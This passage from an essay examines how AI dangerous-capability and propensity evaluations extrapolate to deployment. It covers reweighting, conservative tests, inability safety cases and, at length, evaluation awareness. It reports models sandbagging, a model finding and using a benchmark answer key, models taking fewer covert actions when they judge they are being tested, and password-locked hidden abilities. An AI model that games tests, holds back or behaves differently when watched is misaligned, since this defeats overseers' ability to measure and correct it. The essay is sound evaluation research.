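Pearl and Bareinboim do not discuss AI evaluations, but their formula fits an invented cyber case. Let $y$ be the takeover of a network, $do(x)$ an attack using a particular model, and $z$ whether the network has defenders. In the test, the model takes over 60% of undefended networks and 10% of defended ones. If 80% of the test networks are undefended, its overall success rate is

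$$0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.50$$

Among the companies that criminals attack, suppose that only 20% are undefended. The formula then gives

$$0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.20$$

The evaluator gets the 0.6 and the 0.1 from the test, and the 20% from a survey of companies, which can be done without using the new model to attack any of them.

### A difference that nobody measured

The formula works only if the setting gives no further information about the outcome once the researcher has fixed the treatment and $z$. A single unmeasured difference between the settings can violate this condition.

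Suppose that half of the test networks, defended and undefended alike, ran outdated software. The model took over 90% of the undefended networks with outdated software and 30% of the other undefended ones, which averages to 60%. On defended networks the rates were 15% and 5%, which averages to 10%. If only one in ten of the target companies runs outdated software, the true success rate is

$$0.2 \times 0.36 + 0.8 \times 0.06 = 0.12$$

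If nine in ten do, it is 0.28. An evaluator who had recorded the software's age could have included it in $z$ and got the right answer, but one who hadn't would report 0.20 in both cases.

A correction can even make a good estimate worse. In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, researchers don't know people's ages and use language skill as a stand-in. They may need to reweight the result if skills differ in the target population because people there are older or younger, but they should leave it unchanged if people there are the same age and learned the language earlier. The data could look identical in both cases, so the researchers need to know why the skills differ.

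The same thing could happen if the evaluator sorted company networks by whether the company held a security certificate. In the test, certified companies tend to have good security teams, so the model succeeds against 10% of them and 60% of the rest. Then a government makes certificates compulsory, and the share of companies holding one rises from 20% to 80% without changing their security. The true success rate is still 0.50, but the formula would give 0.20.

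### Does the correction escape the circle?

Khosrowi argues that corrections of this kind tend to lead back into the extrapolator's circle. Two settings can differ in the amount of a factor they contain, such as defended networks, in the strength of that factor's effect, or in causal structure, so that something matters in one setting and not at all in the other. Reweighting corrects only for differences in amount. Khosrowi imagines that supplementary lessons help pupils in one place but hurt them in another, where classmates stigmatise anyone who needs extra help. A researcher who adjusted for the number of pupils taking such lessons would correct in the wrong direction.

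In a simplified version of his equations, the model's chance of taking over a network is

$$b + gW$$

where $b$ is its success rate without defenders, $W$ is 1 if the network has defenders and 0 if it doesn't, and $g$ is the difference that defenders make. In the test, $b$ is 0.6 and $g$ is −0.5. The survey shows how many companies have defenders, but it gives no information about how good they are. If company defenders are weaker than the ones in the test and $g$ is really −0.3, the overall success rate is 0.36 instead of 0.20. To measure $g$ directly, the evaluator would have to let the model attack companies with and without defenders. She would then know the success rate and would no longer need the test.

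Khosrowi first made this argument against reweighting methods in economics. *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?* (Khosrowi 2021) extends it to Bareinboim and Pearl's approach. He accepts that they show which conclusions follow from which assumptions, but objects that they say little about how to support those assumptions.

Pearl and Bareinboim say their method requires background knowledge about where two populations might differ, but they also show that the circle can sometimes be avoided. They call an effect "trivially transportable" if researchers could work it out from observations of the target alone. The experiment is then redundant, as critics of extrapolation say. Researchers can work out other effects only by combining the experiment with observations of the target. The invented cyber case is of this second kind, since no survey of defenders would show how often an unreleased model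 could beat them.

*Causal Inference Across Populations*, Weinberger's 2015 dissertation, predates both of Khosrowi's papers and explains what the combination achieves. Researchers assume that some causal relationships are the same in both settings, and use partial information about the target for the rest. Suppose having a job makes former prisoners less likely to reoffend because it gives them money. A researcher can look up wages in a new city fairly easily, even if she can't measure how money affects reoffending there. If the wages match those in the original study, she has more reason to expect a similar effect. Weinberger admits that this doesn't settle how confident the researcher should be.

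Khosrowi's objection shows that reweighting alone can't justify a forecast. But after reweighting, the evaluator only has to ask whether a few particular numbers carry over to deployment, rather than whether the whole test is like deployment. She can also check how much those numbers affect the forecast. If the model's success rate against real defenders is anywhere between 0.05 and 0.30, and the other figures are right, its overall success rate is between 0.16 and 0.36. To check that a factor works in the same direction in both settings, she might interview people who investigate intrusions for a living, much as Khosrowi suggests asking residents about bed nets.

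*Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms* (Pearl, 2019) discusses cases in which the diagram alone doesn't justify carrying a result over, but a further assumption about how causes combine to produce the outcome does. For example, the evaluator might assume that, of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, defenders stop the same share of the model's as of humans'. If they stop five in six of the human attacks, she can estimate from the model's 60% success rate on undefended networks that its rate on defended ones is 10%. A weaker assumption, that defenders never make an attack easier, doesn't yield an estimate, but it does imply that the rate on defended networks is at most 60%.

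### Tests that err on the side of danger

Evaluators who know how a test differs from deployment can design a conservative test, in which every known difference makes the model look more dangerous. They remove the model's safeguards, give it good tools and a large budget, use the best elicitation they can, and leave the network undefended. If the model still fails at the task, they argue that it would also fail in deployment, where conditions are harder.

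In symbols, with $p_T$ for the success rate in the test and $p_D$ for the rate in deployment, they claim that

$$p_D \le p_T$$

This holds if deployment is at least as hard as the test overall. In practice, evaluators argue for it one condition at a time, so they must also assume that they haven't overlooked a condition that makes deployment easier, and that their changes don't interfere with one another. For instance, if retraining a model to remove its refusals also damages its hacking skills, the test becomes less conservative.

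An evaluator can argue that real conditions are harder than the test with much less knowledge of deployment than they would need to estimate how much harder. For example, they can be fairly sure that a security team makes attacks less likely to succeed without knowing how many attacks the team stops. Even this has exceptions, because security software can contain flaws that let an attacker in.

A test that is easier than deployment in one respect may be harder in another, so it is not necessarily conservative. On The Last Ones, the lack of defenders makes success more likely, but the cap on tokens makes it less likely, so Claude Mythos Preview's success rate there is neither an upper nor a lower bound on its success rate in deployment. AISI's harder range, Zero Energy, has no real users who might report an attack, but also none whom an attacker might trick into giving up a password.

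Even a carefully designed conservative test can fail to give a ceiling. Users may know the subject better than the evaluators, build better tools, or think of an approach that nobody tested. New techniques may also appear after the test, and the developer can't withdraw the model if someone has stolen it or if its parameters have been published.

Criminals can also make more attempts. Suppose the model fails 300 times in a row in testing. If the attempts are independent, this rules out a success rate above about 1% at the 95% level. But a criminal who has a 1% chance on each attempt and makes 300 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer who worries about any successful attack therefore needs a much lower bound on the success rate per attempt.

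### Arguments that a model is unable to do harm

Developers can use conservative tests in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe. An inability argument is a safety case based on the claim that the model lacks the skill to cause a particular harm. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues published a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks. In this template, the developer first describes how someone could use the model to cause serious harm. The developer then derives proxy tasks from these descriptions, specifies the test conditions, and uses the results to argue that the model can't do the dangerous tasks.

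The conservative conditions help show that a model that fails a proxy task would also fail the corresponding task in deployment, but they don't rule out other ways the harm could happen.

The argument was easier to make in 2024, before any model could finish The Last Ones or Zero Energy. If a model completes these ranges, its developer can't use them to argue that it is unable to attack corporate networks. The developer could still argue that the model would fail against networks with active security teams, but would need a test that includes such teams. Otherwise it has to argue that safeguards and access restrictions will keep criminals from using the ability, which requires evidence about the safeguards.

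When evaluators test a model's safeguards and fail to get harmful answers, the developer may similarly cite that failure as evidence that the model is safe to release. The preprint *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) finds that developers rarely publish enough detail for anyone to judge such evidence. A preliminary review of nine public disclosures from AI developers found only one measure with exact counts of both harmful results and trials. Without both counts, readers can't calculate how high the true rate of harmful results might be.

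### Can an evaluation set an upper bound?

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can establish lower bounds on what a model can do but not upper bounds, because there is no principled way to tell whether the evaluators brought out the most the model could do. Inability arguments seem to conflict with this claim.

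Barnett and Thiergart give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, it exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of programming error. A team called Project Naptime then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. The original 5% was therefore far below what the model could do. Barnett and Thiergart thought later models might depend less on such software, but they called this prediction very uncertain.

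They also warn that a model can pick up skills from information it receives while working. A model that is nearly good enough at each part of a dangerous task might therefore reach the required level during an attack, even though it failed every part in testing.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that misuse is easier to assess than a model's full ability. A criminal can use only what he manages to get out of the model, so evaluators need to be better than he is at finding dangerous uses, but they don't need to find the limit of what the model can do. They can gain an advantage by testing a version without safeguards or by training the model for the dangerous task, which ordinary customers can't do.

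A conservative test can therefore put an upper limit on what a particular group of attackers could do with a model, even if it can't put one on what the model could do in anyone's hands. The limit is more convincing for amateurs than for governments, which may have more expertise and money than the evaluators. It also depends on keeping the model's parameters secret, because anyone who obtains them can retrain the model too. Barnett and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that evaluators had established even this narrower limit, and thought it extremely likely that tests at the time were missing important threats or bringing out too little of the models' ability.

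A developer making an inability argument should therefore specify which attackers it covers and how long it should hold. A conservative test could support the claim that "amateurs using our service will not be able to do this with the current model in the next six months." "This model cannot do this" is much harder to defend, and a developer would need that claim, or something close to it, before publishing the model's parameters. An inability argument also doesn't cover a model that acts on its own, because the model might use abilities that no evaluator had brought out.

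### When even the direction is unknown

Sometimes the evaluator can't tell whether a difference makes the test easier or harder than deployment. For example, the lack of real users on a range helps the model by removing witnesses but hurts it by removing people to deceive, and she might not know which effect is larger. If the model succeeded, she can say it can do the task under the test conditions, but she can't estimate its performance in deployment or give an upper or lower bound.

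Making a vaguer claim about deployment, as Steel does, doesn't automatically solve the problem. Weinberger replies that even claiming a cause has some effect in the target setting requires some knowledge of effect sizes. Suppose a model raises people's success rate by 30 percentage points in a test. To conclude that it would help them at all in deployment, the evaluator needs to know that the differences between test and deployment don't remove the whole 30 points.

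Kaur shows that anyone using a test to argue that a model is safe needs an assumption that links the test to deployment. Without one, a test with no harmful results puts no upper limit on the rate of harm in deployment. Suppose a model gives harmful answers only to one unusual type of request. If that type makes up one in 10,000 of the requests in the test, a test of 520 requests has a 95% chance of finding no harmful answers. If it makes up 99% of the requests in deployment, nearly every answer there will be harmful.

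This example is extreme, but test requests do differ from real ones. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 messages from real chatbot users. By two measures of similarity in wording and meaning, the test requests were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. The comparison doesn't show whether the test requests resemble those of real attackers, since most of the users were presumably not attacking anything. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, and thinks building one matters more than making the existing tests longer.

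If the evaluator knows how much of deployment the test covers, she can recover a limited claim. Suppose that a share $s$ of real cases are enough like the test that she trusts the test's success rate $p_T$ for them, and that she knows nothing about the rest. Then

$$s\,p_T \le p_D \le s\,p_T + (1 - s)$$

If the test covers 70% of real cases and the model succeeds on half of those, its success rate in deployment is between 35% and 65%. If the test covers only 20%, the range is from 10% to 90%. The evaluator still needs to know something about deployment to estimate $s$, the share of real cases the test covers, so the circularity remains.

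### A limit that remains when the test is a perfect match

Even a test that matches deployment exactly may be too short to show that a rare harm is absent. Kaur considers 520 requests, the size of AdvBench, with no harmful answers. An evaluator wants to know whether the model gives a harmful answer to one request in 1,000 or one in 2,000. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower rate:

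$$\left(\frac{1 - 0.001}{1 - 0.0005}\right)^{520} \approx 0.77$$

A ratio of 1 would mean the result was no evidence either way. If the evaluator had thought the two rates equally likely before the test, she would still give the higher one a 44% chance afterward. Over a million similar requests, the higher rate would produce 500 more harmful answers than the lower one.

The test distinguishes the two rates so poorly partly because they are close together. But even if the alternative to one in 1,000 is that the model never gives a harmful answer, the ratio is 0.59, and the rate of one in 1,000 still has a 37% chance of being the true one.

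Kaur doesn't conclude that clean results are worthless. After 520 independent trials without harm, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the harm rate is below 0.57%, or about one in 174. The same result is strong evidence about more common harms. If the rate is either 1% or 0.5%, it reduces the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. Rarer harms require more trials. To shift the odds tenfold towards a rate half as high, an evaluator needs 4,602 clean trials if the higher rate is one in 1,000, and 460,514 if it is one in 100,000.

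These figures assume that the trials are independent, but test writers often produce many requests from the same template. If requests come in families of ten, and answers within a family have a correlation of 0.1, then 520 requests give only about as much information as 270 independent ones. The mathematics is simple and largely dates from the 1980s, as Kaur acknowledges, and the harm rates are assumed rather than measured. But any developer who reports a clean test can do the same calculation.

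Instead of adding more requests, an evaluator can use a procedure that is better at telling dangerous models from safe ones. Kaur imagines a campaign by skilled testers that would draw a harmful answer from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one such campaign finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{1 - 0.9}{1 - 0.1} \approx 0.11$$

It would take about 4,400 clean requests to match this when distinguishing a rate of one in 1,000 from a rate of one in 2,000. But a campaign that succeeded equally often against acceptable and dangerous models would be useless, however high its success rate.

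By the same reasoning, making a test more conservative makes a pass weaker evidence of danger. Suppose that 99% of dangerous models pass a very easy test, but so do 70% of models that would be harmless in deployment. Starting from even odds, a failure lowers the chance that the model is dangerous to 3%, while a pass raises it only to 59%. Such a test can clear weak models, but a developer whose model passes will need a more realistic test to find out whether it is dangerous.

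To use this reasoning on a real model, an evaluator needs to know how often her procedure works on dangerous models. Kaur recommends measuring this on a reference model known to have the ability in question. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none publish the result. The measurement carries over only if the reference model and the model under test respond to testing in the same way. If the model under test can tell that it is being tested and holds back, its clean result is weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.

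## When the model can tell a test from deployment

Toxicologists have to ask whether rats and people process a poison alike, but they can assume that a rat would process it the same way outside a study. An AI model may behave differently in a test if something in its instructions or surroundings shows that it is being tested. In that case, the test has to look like deployment to the model as well as to the evaluator. A cyber range could match a company's network in every way that matters to a human attacker and still predict the model's behaviour there poorly, because a small detail shows that it is a test.

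Researchers use "evaluation awareness" both for a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested and for changes in its behavior when it does. A model may have the ability without ever acting on it. The term also need not imply consciousness. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) claims only that signs of a test have become one of the inputs that affect what a model does.

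### When awareness spoils a capability result

Awareness of being tested is most obviously a problem for tests of propensity, because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test. It may also behave worse if it can tell that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences. In tests of capability, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), the model may instead deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, or use its knowledge of the test to cheat.

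| What the model does when it recognises a test | Effect on the capability result | Claim this undermines |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back or refuses | Too low | "The model cannot" |
| Finds the answers instead of doing the task | Too high | "The model can" |
| Tries as hard as usual | None | Neither |
| Tries harder than it would for a user | Closer to the most it can do | Neither, though the result overstates ordinary use |

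Holding back barely weakens the evidence from a pass. In the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, a model with the capacity passed the test 60% of the time, and a model that failed had a 29% chance of having it. If models with the capacity hold back half the times they would have passed, their pass rate drops to 30%, and the chance that a failing model has the capacity rises to 41%. A model that passes still has a 97% chance of having it.

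Cheating has the opposite effect. Vishwarupe and colleagues recount an incident that Anthropic reported in March 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 was tested on BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research. The model noted that the questions were extremely specific, as benchmark questions often are, and guessed that it was taking BrowseComp. It then found the answer key and used it. Finding the key took research skill, but an ordinary user's question has no answer key, so the success was not evidence that the model could have answered the question without one.

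Removing leaked answers may hardly change the average score. In a correction to the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests, Anthropic says an improved check found 11 unintended solutions in one version of the test. After Anthropic removed the leaks and reran those problems, the model still solved 8, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. (A model can also come across a leaked answer without recognising the test.) But a claim that a model can do something dangerous may rest on one or two successes, so an evaluator needs to check in the logs that those were genuine.

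Deliberate underperformance is harder to find because it looks like inability. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's description of a check in which an AI grader looked for sandbagging and refusals in 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from dangerous-capability tests. As he presents it, Anthropic reasoned that a model that was holding back might not always mention it, but would probably mention it at least once. He doubts that this will stay true of more capable models, where it matters most.

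### Tests are safe and deployment is not

*The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that one difference between test and deployment will always remain. The post concerns propensity tests, which check whether an untrusted model would do something catastrophic after release. Evaluators have to limit the harm the model could do during the test, or the test itself could be catastrophic. But a useful deployment gives the model some power to affect the world, and therefore to do harm. A sufficiently intelligent model could tell test from deployment by whether the setting is safe or dangerous.

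The model would not have to tell tests from deployment correctly every time. It could behave well whenever it was unsure and still cause a disaster by misbehaving in a few situations that it recognised as both real and dangerous.

Evaluators can make tests harder to tell from deployment. When Anthropic rewrote its test scenarios to be more plausible and added a check for realism, signs of evaluation awareness became less common in a trial on 10 models. The post accepts that current models have limited intelligence, so a test might be realistic enough for a particular model. The gap between test and deployment also depends on how much power the model has in deployment. A safe test can come closer to real conditions for a model that only answers written questions than for one that runs a company's computers.

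For dangerous-capability evaluations, the argument matters mainly when a model fails. It gives no reason to doubt that Claude Mythos Preview took over the network in The Last Ones. But it weakens the evidence that a model can't do harm, because a model that held back whenever it recognised a test would fail every time. Making the test more conservative may not help. For example, removing the defenders from a range makes it easier to attack, but may also make it easier to recognise as a test.

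An evaluator might try to measure how well her model can tell a test from deployment. She would have to deploy the model to see how it behaves there, yet she wants the measurement to decide whether deploying it is safe. Signals inside the model or remarks in its written reasoning might serve as indirect measures. But the post points out that she would need deployment data to show that these measures work, so she faces the extrapolator's circle again when she tries to measure awareness.

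### A mock test and a mock deployment

An evaluator could build a mock deployment and compare the model's behaviour there with its behaviour in a mock test. But the mock deployment also has to be safe, so it is another test. A capable model could recognise both as tests, behave the same way in both, and behave differently after release.

A commenter on the post suggests that the evaluator could strengthen the comparison by showing that her mock test and mock deployment are easier to tell apart than a real test and a real deployment. If the model can't tell the mock pair apart, it presumably can't tell the real pair apart either. The commenter admits that this only moves much of the difficulty. To know how hard the real pair is to tell apart, the evaluator would have to know every sign that might distinguish them, and she may have overlooked an obvious one. This repeats the similarity regress,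 because she began by asking whether her test was like deployment and now has to ask whether the difference between two mock settings is like the difference between two real ones.

Another commenter proposes a series of increasingly realistic tests. If the model recognises the crude tests but stops noticing at some level of realism, perhaps it can't recognise anything more realistic. However, a model could pretend to stop noticing. Someone on the forum replies that it is hard to force a model to report honestly without measuring its performance in real deployment.

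### Human testers in place of the model

*Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift* offers a partial answer, which is to have trusted people try to tell a test from a mock deployment. People can safely work where real harm is possible, with access to the internet and a computing cluster, so the mock deployment can be dangerous in the way real deployment is. If human experts can't distinguish it from a test, a model at about their level may not be able to either.

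Language models pick up some patterns that people miss, and they are good at inferring from a short text who wrote it and why. The researchers therefore suggest training the model itself to classify correctly labeled records of what the human testers did. They think a model at this level is unlikely to be able to resist such training, so the trained classifier should show most of what the model could infer from those records. Evaluators could likewise overcome deliberate underperformance on a dangerous task by training the model on that task, if they had enough correct examples.

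The argument holds only if the human testers, with the classifier's help, are at least as good as the model at telling test from deployment, and if their exercise is similar enough to the model's situation. The researchers think the main gap is in the first condition. A model might use its skill at reading small clues to decide where to look next, but the classifier can analyze only what people have already chosen to look at.

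They worry less about the second condition, because nothing is trying to exploit the differences between the human exercise and the model's situation. Some of these differences also give people an advantage. For example, people notice how long a simulated customer takes to reply, which a model may not be able to do directly. If people still fail, their failure is stronger evidence.

The exercise would be expensive, so the researchers suggest starting with cheaper checks. Evaluators can train a classifier on the opening instructions alone, or on records of a released model at work. These checks can expose an obviously unrealistic test, but they can't show that a newer, more capable model would be fooled. The researchers do not expect even the full exercise to work for models well above human level.

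A commenter raises a problem of scale. Suppose one situation in a million contains an unmistakable sign of real deployment. A team that examined 10,000 situations would have about a 1% chance of finding one, but a model deployed in a billion situations would encounter about a thousand.

### What an average score hides

Vishwarupe and colleagues want to measure how much a test setting changes behaviour, whether or not the model recognises it as a test. They compare the same task in two kinds of context, meaning the instructions, tools and formatting that surround it. For some property of the model's behaviour, such as its success rate, let $P_T$ be the average value in test-like contexts and $P_D$ the average in deployment-like ones. The Evaluation Differential is

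$$\text{ED} = P_T - P_D$$

The Evaluation Differential resembles the earlier difference between a model's success rate in a test and in deployment, $p_T - p_D$, but is narrower. If real companies have defenders and a range does not, a model will do worse in deployment even if it behaves the same way in both. The Evaluation Differential leaves out this effect because the task stays the same and only the context changes.

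Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that an average score cannot reveal the differential. Suppose that half of the runs use test-like contexts and half use deployment-like ones. One model always shows the property in test-like contexts and never in the others. A second shows it half of the time everywhere. Their averages are

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = \tfrac{1}{2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

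The averages are equal, but the differential is 1 for the first model and 0 for the second. More runs would not distinguish the models, but reporting the two contexts separately would. Most benchmarks don't mix the two contexts. If every run looks like a test, the score estimates $P_T$ and gives no information about $P_D$.

Their worked example shows how this can reverse a conclusion about safety. A model schemes in 5% of test runs, and the developer claims that it will do so in no more than 10% of cases in deployment. Suppose other evidence suggests that the test setting lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, so the differential is −0.20. Then

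$$P_D = 0.05 - (-0.20) = 0.25$$

The test result is within the limit, but the deployment rate is two and a half times the limit. The example is about propensity, and its numbers are invented. The same calculation would apply to a model that completed 5% of attacks in a test because it held back, but would complete 25% for a criminal.

As a source for the −0.20, Vishwarupe and colleagues point to experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. When the experimenters suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, it took more covert actions, and when they introduced reasoning about being in an evaluation, it took fewer. This is good evidence that awareness affected the measured propensity for covert action. But the suppressed runs were still tests, and Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that these runs can't substitute for runs in deployment.

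Evaluators also have to construct the deployment-like contexts in the Evaluation Differential. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend building several versions and asking independent raters to tell them apart from the test-like ones. They concede that a model may detect features the raters miss. A differential of zero could therefore mean that the model behaves the same way in tests and deployment, or that it recognised both contexts as tests.

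When nobody can estimate the differential, a claim about deployment is called "undetermined" and treated as weakened until someone finds more evidence. Sometimes the obstacle is practical, such as too little access to the model or too small a budget. In other cases the task exists only as a test, so there is no real situation to imitate. Some dangerous-capability evaluations come close to this. An evaluator can imitate real customers' requests for help with code, but has no real request for help with an unprecedented biological attack to imitate.

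### How often models recognise tests

Anthropic has looked for signs of recognition inside its models. A language model represents the text it is working on as long lists of numbers, called activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe these numbers in words and another to reconstruct the numbers from the description. They sampled 50 points in each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response as showing recognition if the description at any of those points referred to a test. An AI grader judged the descriptions, and it agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 descriptions they graded by hand.

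Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that the model recognized a test on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, which tests coding ability. The figure was 16% in a propensity test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, and below 1% in real conversations whose users had allowed Anthropic to train on them. In a second comparison, the method flagged two of 50 records from the coding tool Claude Code, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test.

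The researchers warn that 26% is not the model's estimate of how likely it is to be in a test. The figure also depends heavily on the number of points sampled. If 0.6% of points showed recognition independently, sampling 50 points per response would flag 26% of responses. The method also missed some recognition, since it found less than the model had openly expressed in a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer. The measure is more useful for comparisons. It rose or fell as expected when the researchers altered the relevant activations, and it never rose when they made the prompts of eleven evaluations more realistic.

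Models seem to recognise tests far more often when researchers ask them directly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records in each group of tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. In its reasoning, it mostly cited obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. This shows that the model can recognise tests when asked, but doesn't establish that it was considering the question while it worked.

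Li and colleagues tested 12 models on a harder mixture of 413 test records and 333 real ones. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each of the three commercial families the newest model did best. But the results depended on which model's conversations represented deployment. All the models rated conversations with Claude as more like real use than conversations with other models, and this effect could change the ranking. The method also depends on the models answering honestly, which nobody has tested.

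Measures of evaluation awareness are hard to check because no one can look up whether a model recognised a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a partial solution, a model trained to leave a known marker whenever it recognises an evaluation. Researchers can use this model to check which measures detect that recognition, but they still have to assume the same measures will work on models without the marker.

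### From recognition to behaviour

The evidence that recognizing a test changes what models do is mixed, and most of it concerns propensity rather than capability. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a finding by Anthropic that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes took more misaligned actions when researchers suppressed its expressed awareness of being tested. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

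*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites two other studies that found little effect. In one, only five of 25 models had a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests. In the other, expressing awareness of being evaluated had little effect on behaviour. The paper also reports that models are more sensitive to safety evaluations than to capability evaluations.

The kind of test the model thinks it is in may also matter. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* studied the written reasoning of an open model, Qwen3-32B. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned that the user was testing its ability than when it reasoned that the user was testing its boundaries. An evaluator measuring a dangerous capability needs the model to try, so a task that looks like a safety test may produce refusals that reveal little about ability. The evaluator can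 usually see an open refusal, but might mistake a partial effort for the model's best.

The 26% that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report therefore doesn't show that SWE-bench Verified overstates or understates coding ability. Vishwarupe and colleagues classify the claim that the score reflects ordinary coding work as undetermined, because Anthropic's published results don't show whether performance changed in matched deployment-like conditions.

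### Tests built from real conversations

Evaluators can avoid many signs of a test by building it from real conversations. Williams and colleagues took people's conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. AI graders then counted how often the replies contained any of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, the researchers applied the same graders to its real conversations. They did this for releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

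These simulations correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common in 12 of 13 comparable cases where its rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, got 7 of the 13 right. The simulations also looked real to GPT-5.2, which, when asked, classified 5.1% of them as tests, close to its 5.4% for real conversations.

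The simulations were less good at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, a forecast that every rate would stay the same did about as well overall, though the simulations were closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed a lot. Their largest error was for replies in which the model used the web browser as a calculator while appearing to have searched for something. The simulations predicted 1.7 of these per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software. They estimate that if the software had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

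A low average rate of recognition may also hide a higher rate in the cases that matter for safety. A reader of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* on the Alignment Forum asked whether the simulations in which the model mentioned a test were mostly of this kind. If so, the model could treat ordinary conversations as real and still recognise most of the dangerous ones as tests.

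The safe-to-dangerous shift returns when a model can act as well as talk. Williams and colleagues note that giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harms they are trying to predict. Instead, they had another model simulate the software's responses, using copies of the original code and records of past responses. They then asked a GPT-5.4 judge to pick the real record from a pair in which the other was simulated. The judge chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulator lacked the code and past records. A more capable model might still be able to tell the difference.

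OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get private conversations. Williams and colleagues tried substituting a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and the predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

These results all measure propensity, not the most a determined criminal could get out of a model. Serious misuse may also be too rare to appear in a sample of this size. And the conversations come from users of an older model, who had little reason to ask for help with attacks it plainly couldn't carry out.

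## Checking evaluations against trials, field results and incidents

Researchers can observe some of deployment, and the similarity regress arises only if nobody can observe it. They can watch novices do real laboratory work with a model's help, time programmers on their own projects, and study attacks that have already happened. If an evaluation's results matched what happened in such cases, an evaluator has some reason to trust it in a case she can't check, and physicists defend their instruments in much the same way.

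### Calibration on a known answer

Physicists calibrate an instrument by using it on something they already understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), in which Allan Franklin replies to Harry Collins, gives the example of a new spectrometer, which separates light into its component colours. Hydrogen emits a known pattern of lines. If the spectrometer reproduces the pattern, physicists have more reason to trust its readings of an unfamiliar substance, and if it doesn't, they have good reason to doubt the instrument.

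Franklin applies this to the dispute over gravitational waves, from which Collins drew his regress. Joseph Weber claimed to have detected the waves, but six other experiments found nothing. Weber's critics put pulses of known energy into their own detectors and detected them. When they analysed their data by Weber's preferred method, they could no longer find such pulses, and neither could Weber. Franklin concludes that physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's claim, while Collins thinks they settled the matter by negotiation.

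Collins objects that a pulse made in a laboratory is only a stand-in for a gravitational wave. According to a Cardiff University summary of Collins's research, Weber could have held out longer if he had rejected one of the calibrations. Franklin answers, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, that the gravitational-wave case is unusual. He says that in most experiments the stand-in is clearly good enough, and that where there is doubt, physicists put considerable effort into showing that it is.

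Neither of them was writing about AI, so applying their argument to capability evaluations is a reconstruction. The closest equivalent to the hydrogen lines is a model with a known hidden ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues built such models for *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained each model to perform well on a task only if the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. Then they tried to bring out the ability without the password. Further training on a few good demonstrations often recovered it fully.

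Models like these could serve as the reference models that Kaur recommends. In the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, a pass rate of 60% left a 29% chance that a failing model had the capacity. Suppose an evaluator's elicitation brings out the hidden ability in 18 of 20 reference models. A pass rate of 90% would lower that chance to 9%, but 18 successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate as low as 68%, which would leave the chance at 24%.

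Collins's objection applies here too. A model that researchers have trained to hide an ability may reveal it more easily than one that learned to hold back on its own. The evaluator therefore still has to argue that the first is a good enough stand-in for the second, though this argument only has to cover her elicitation, not the whole test.

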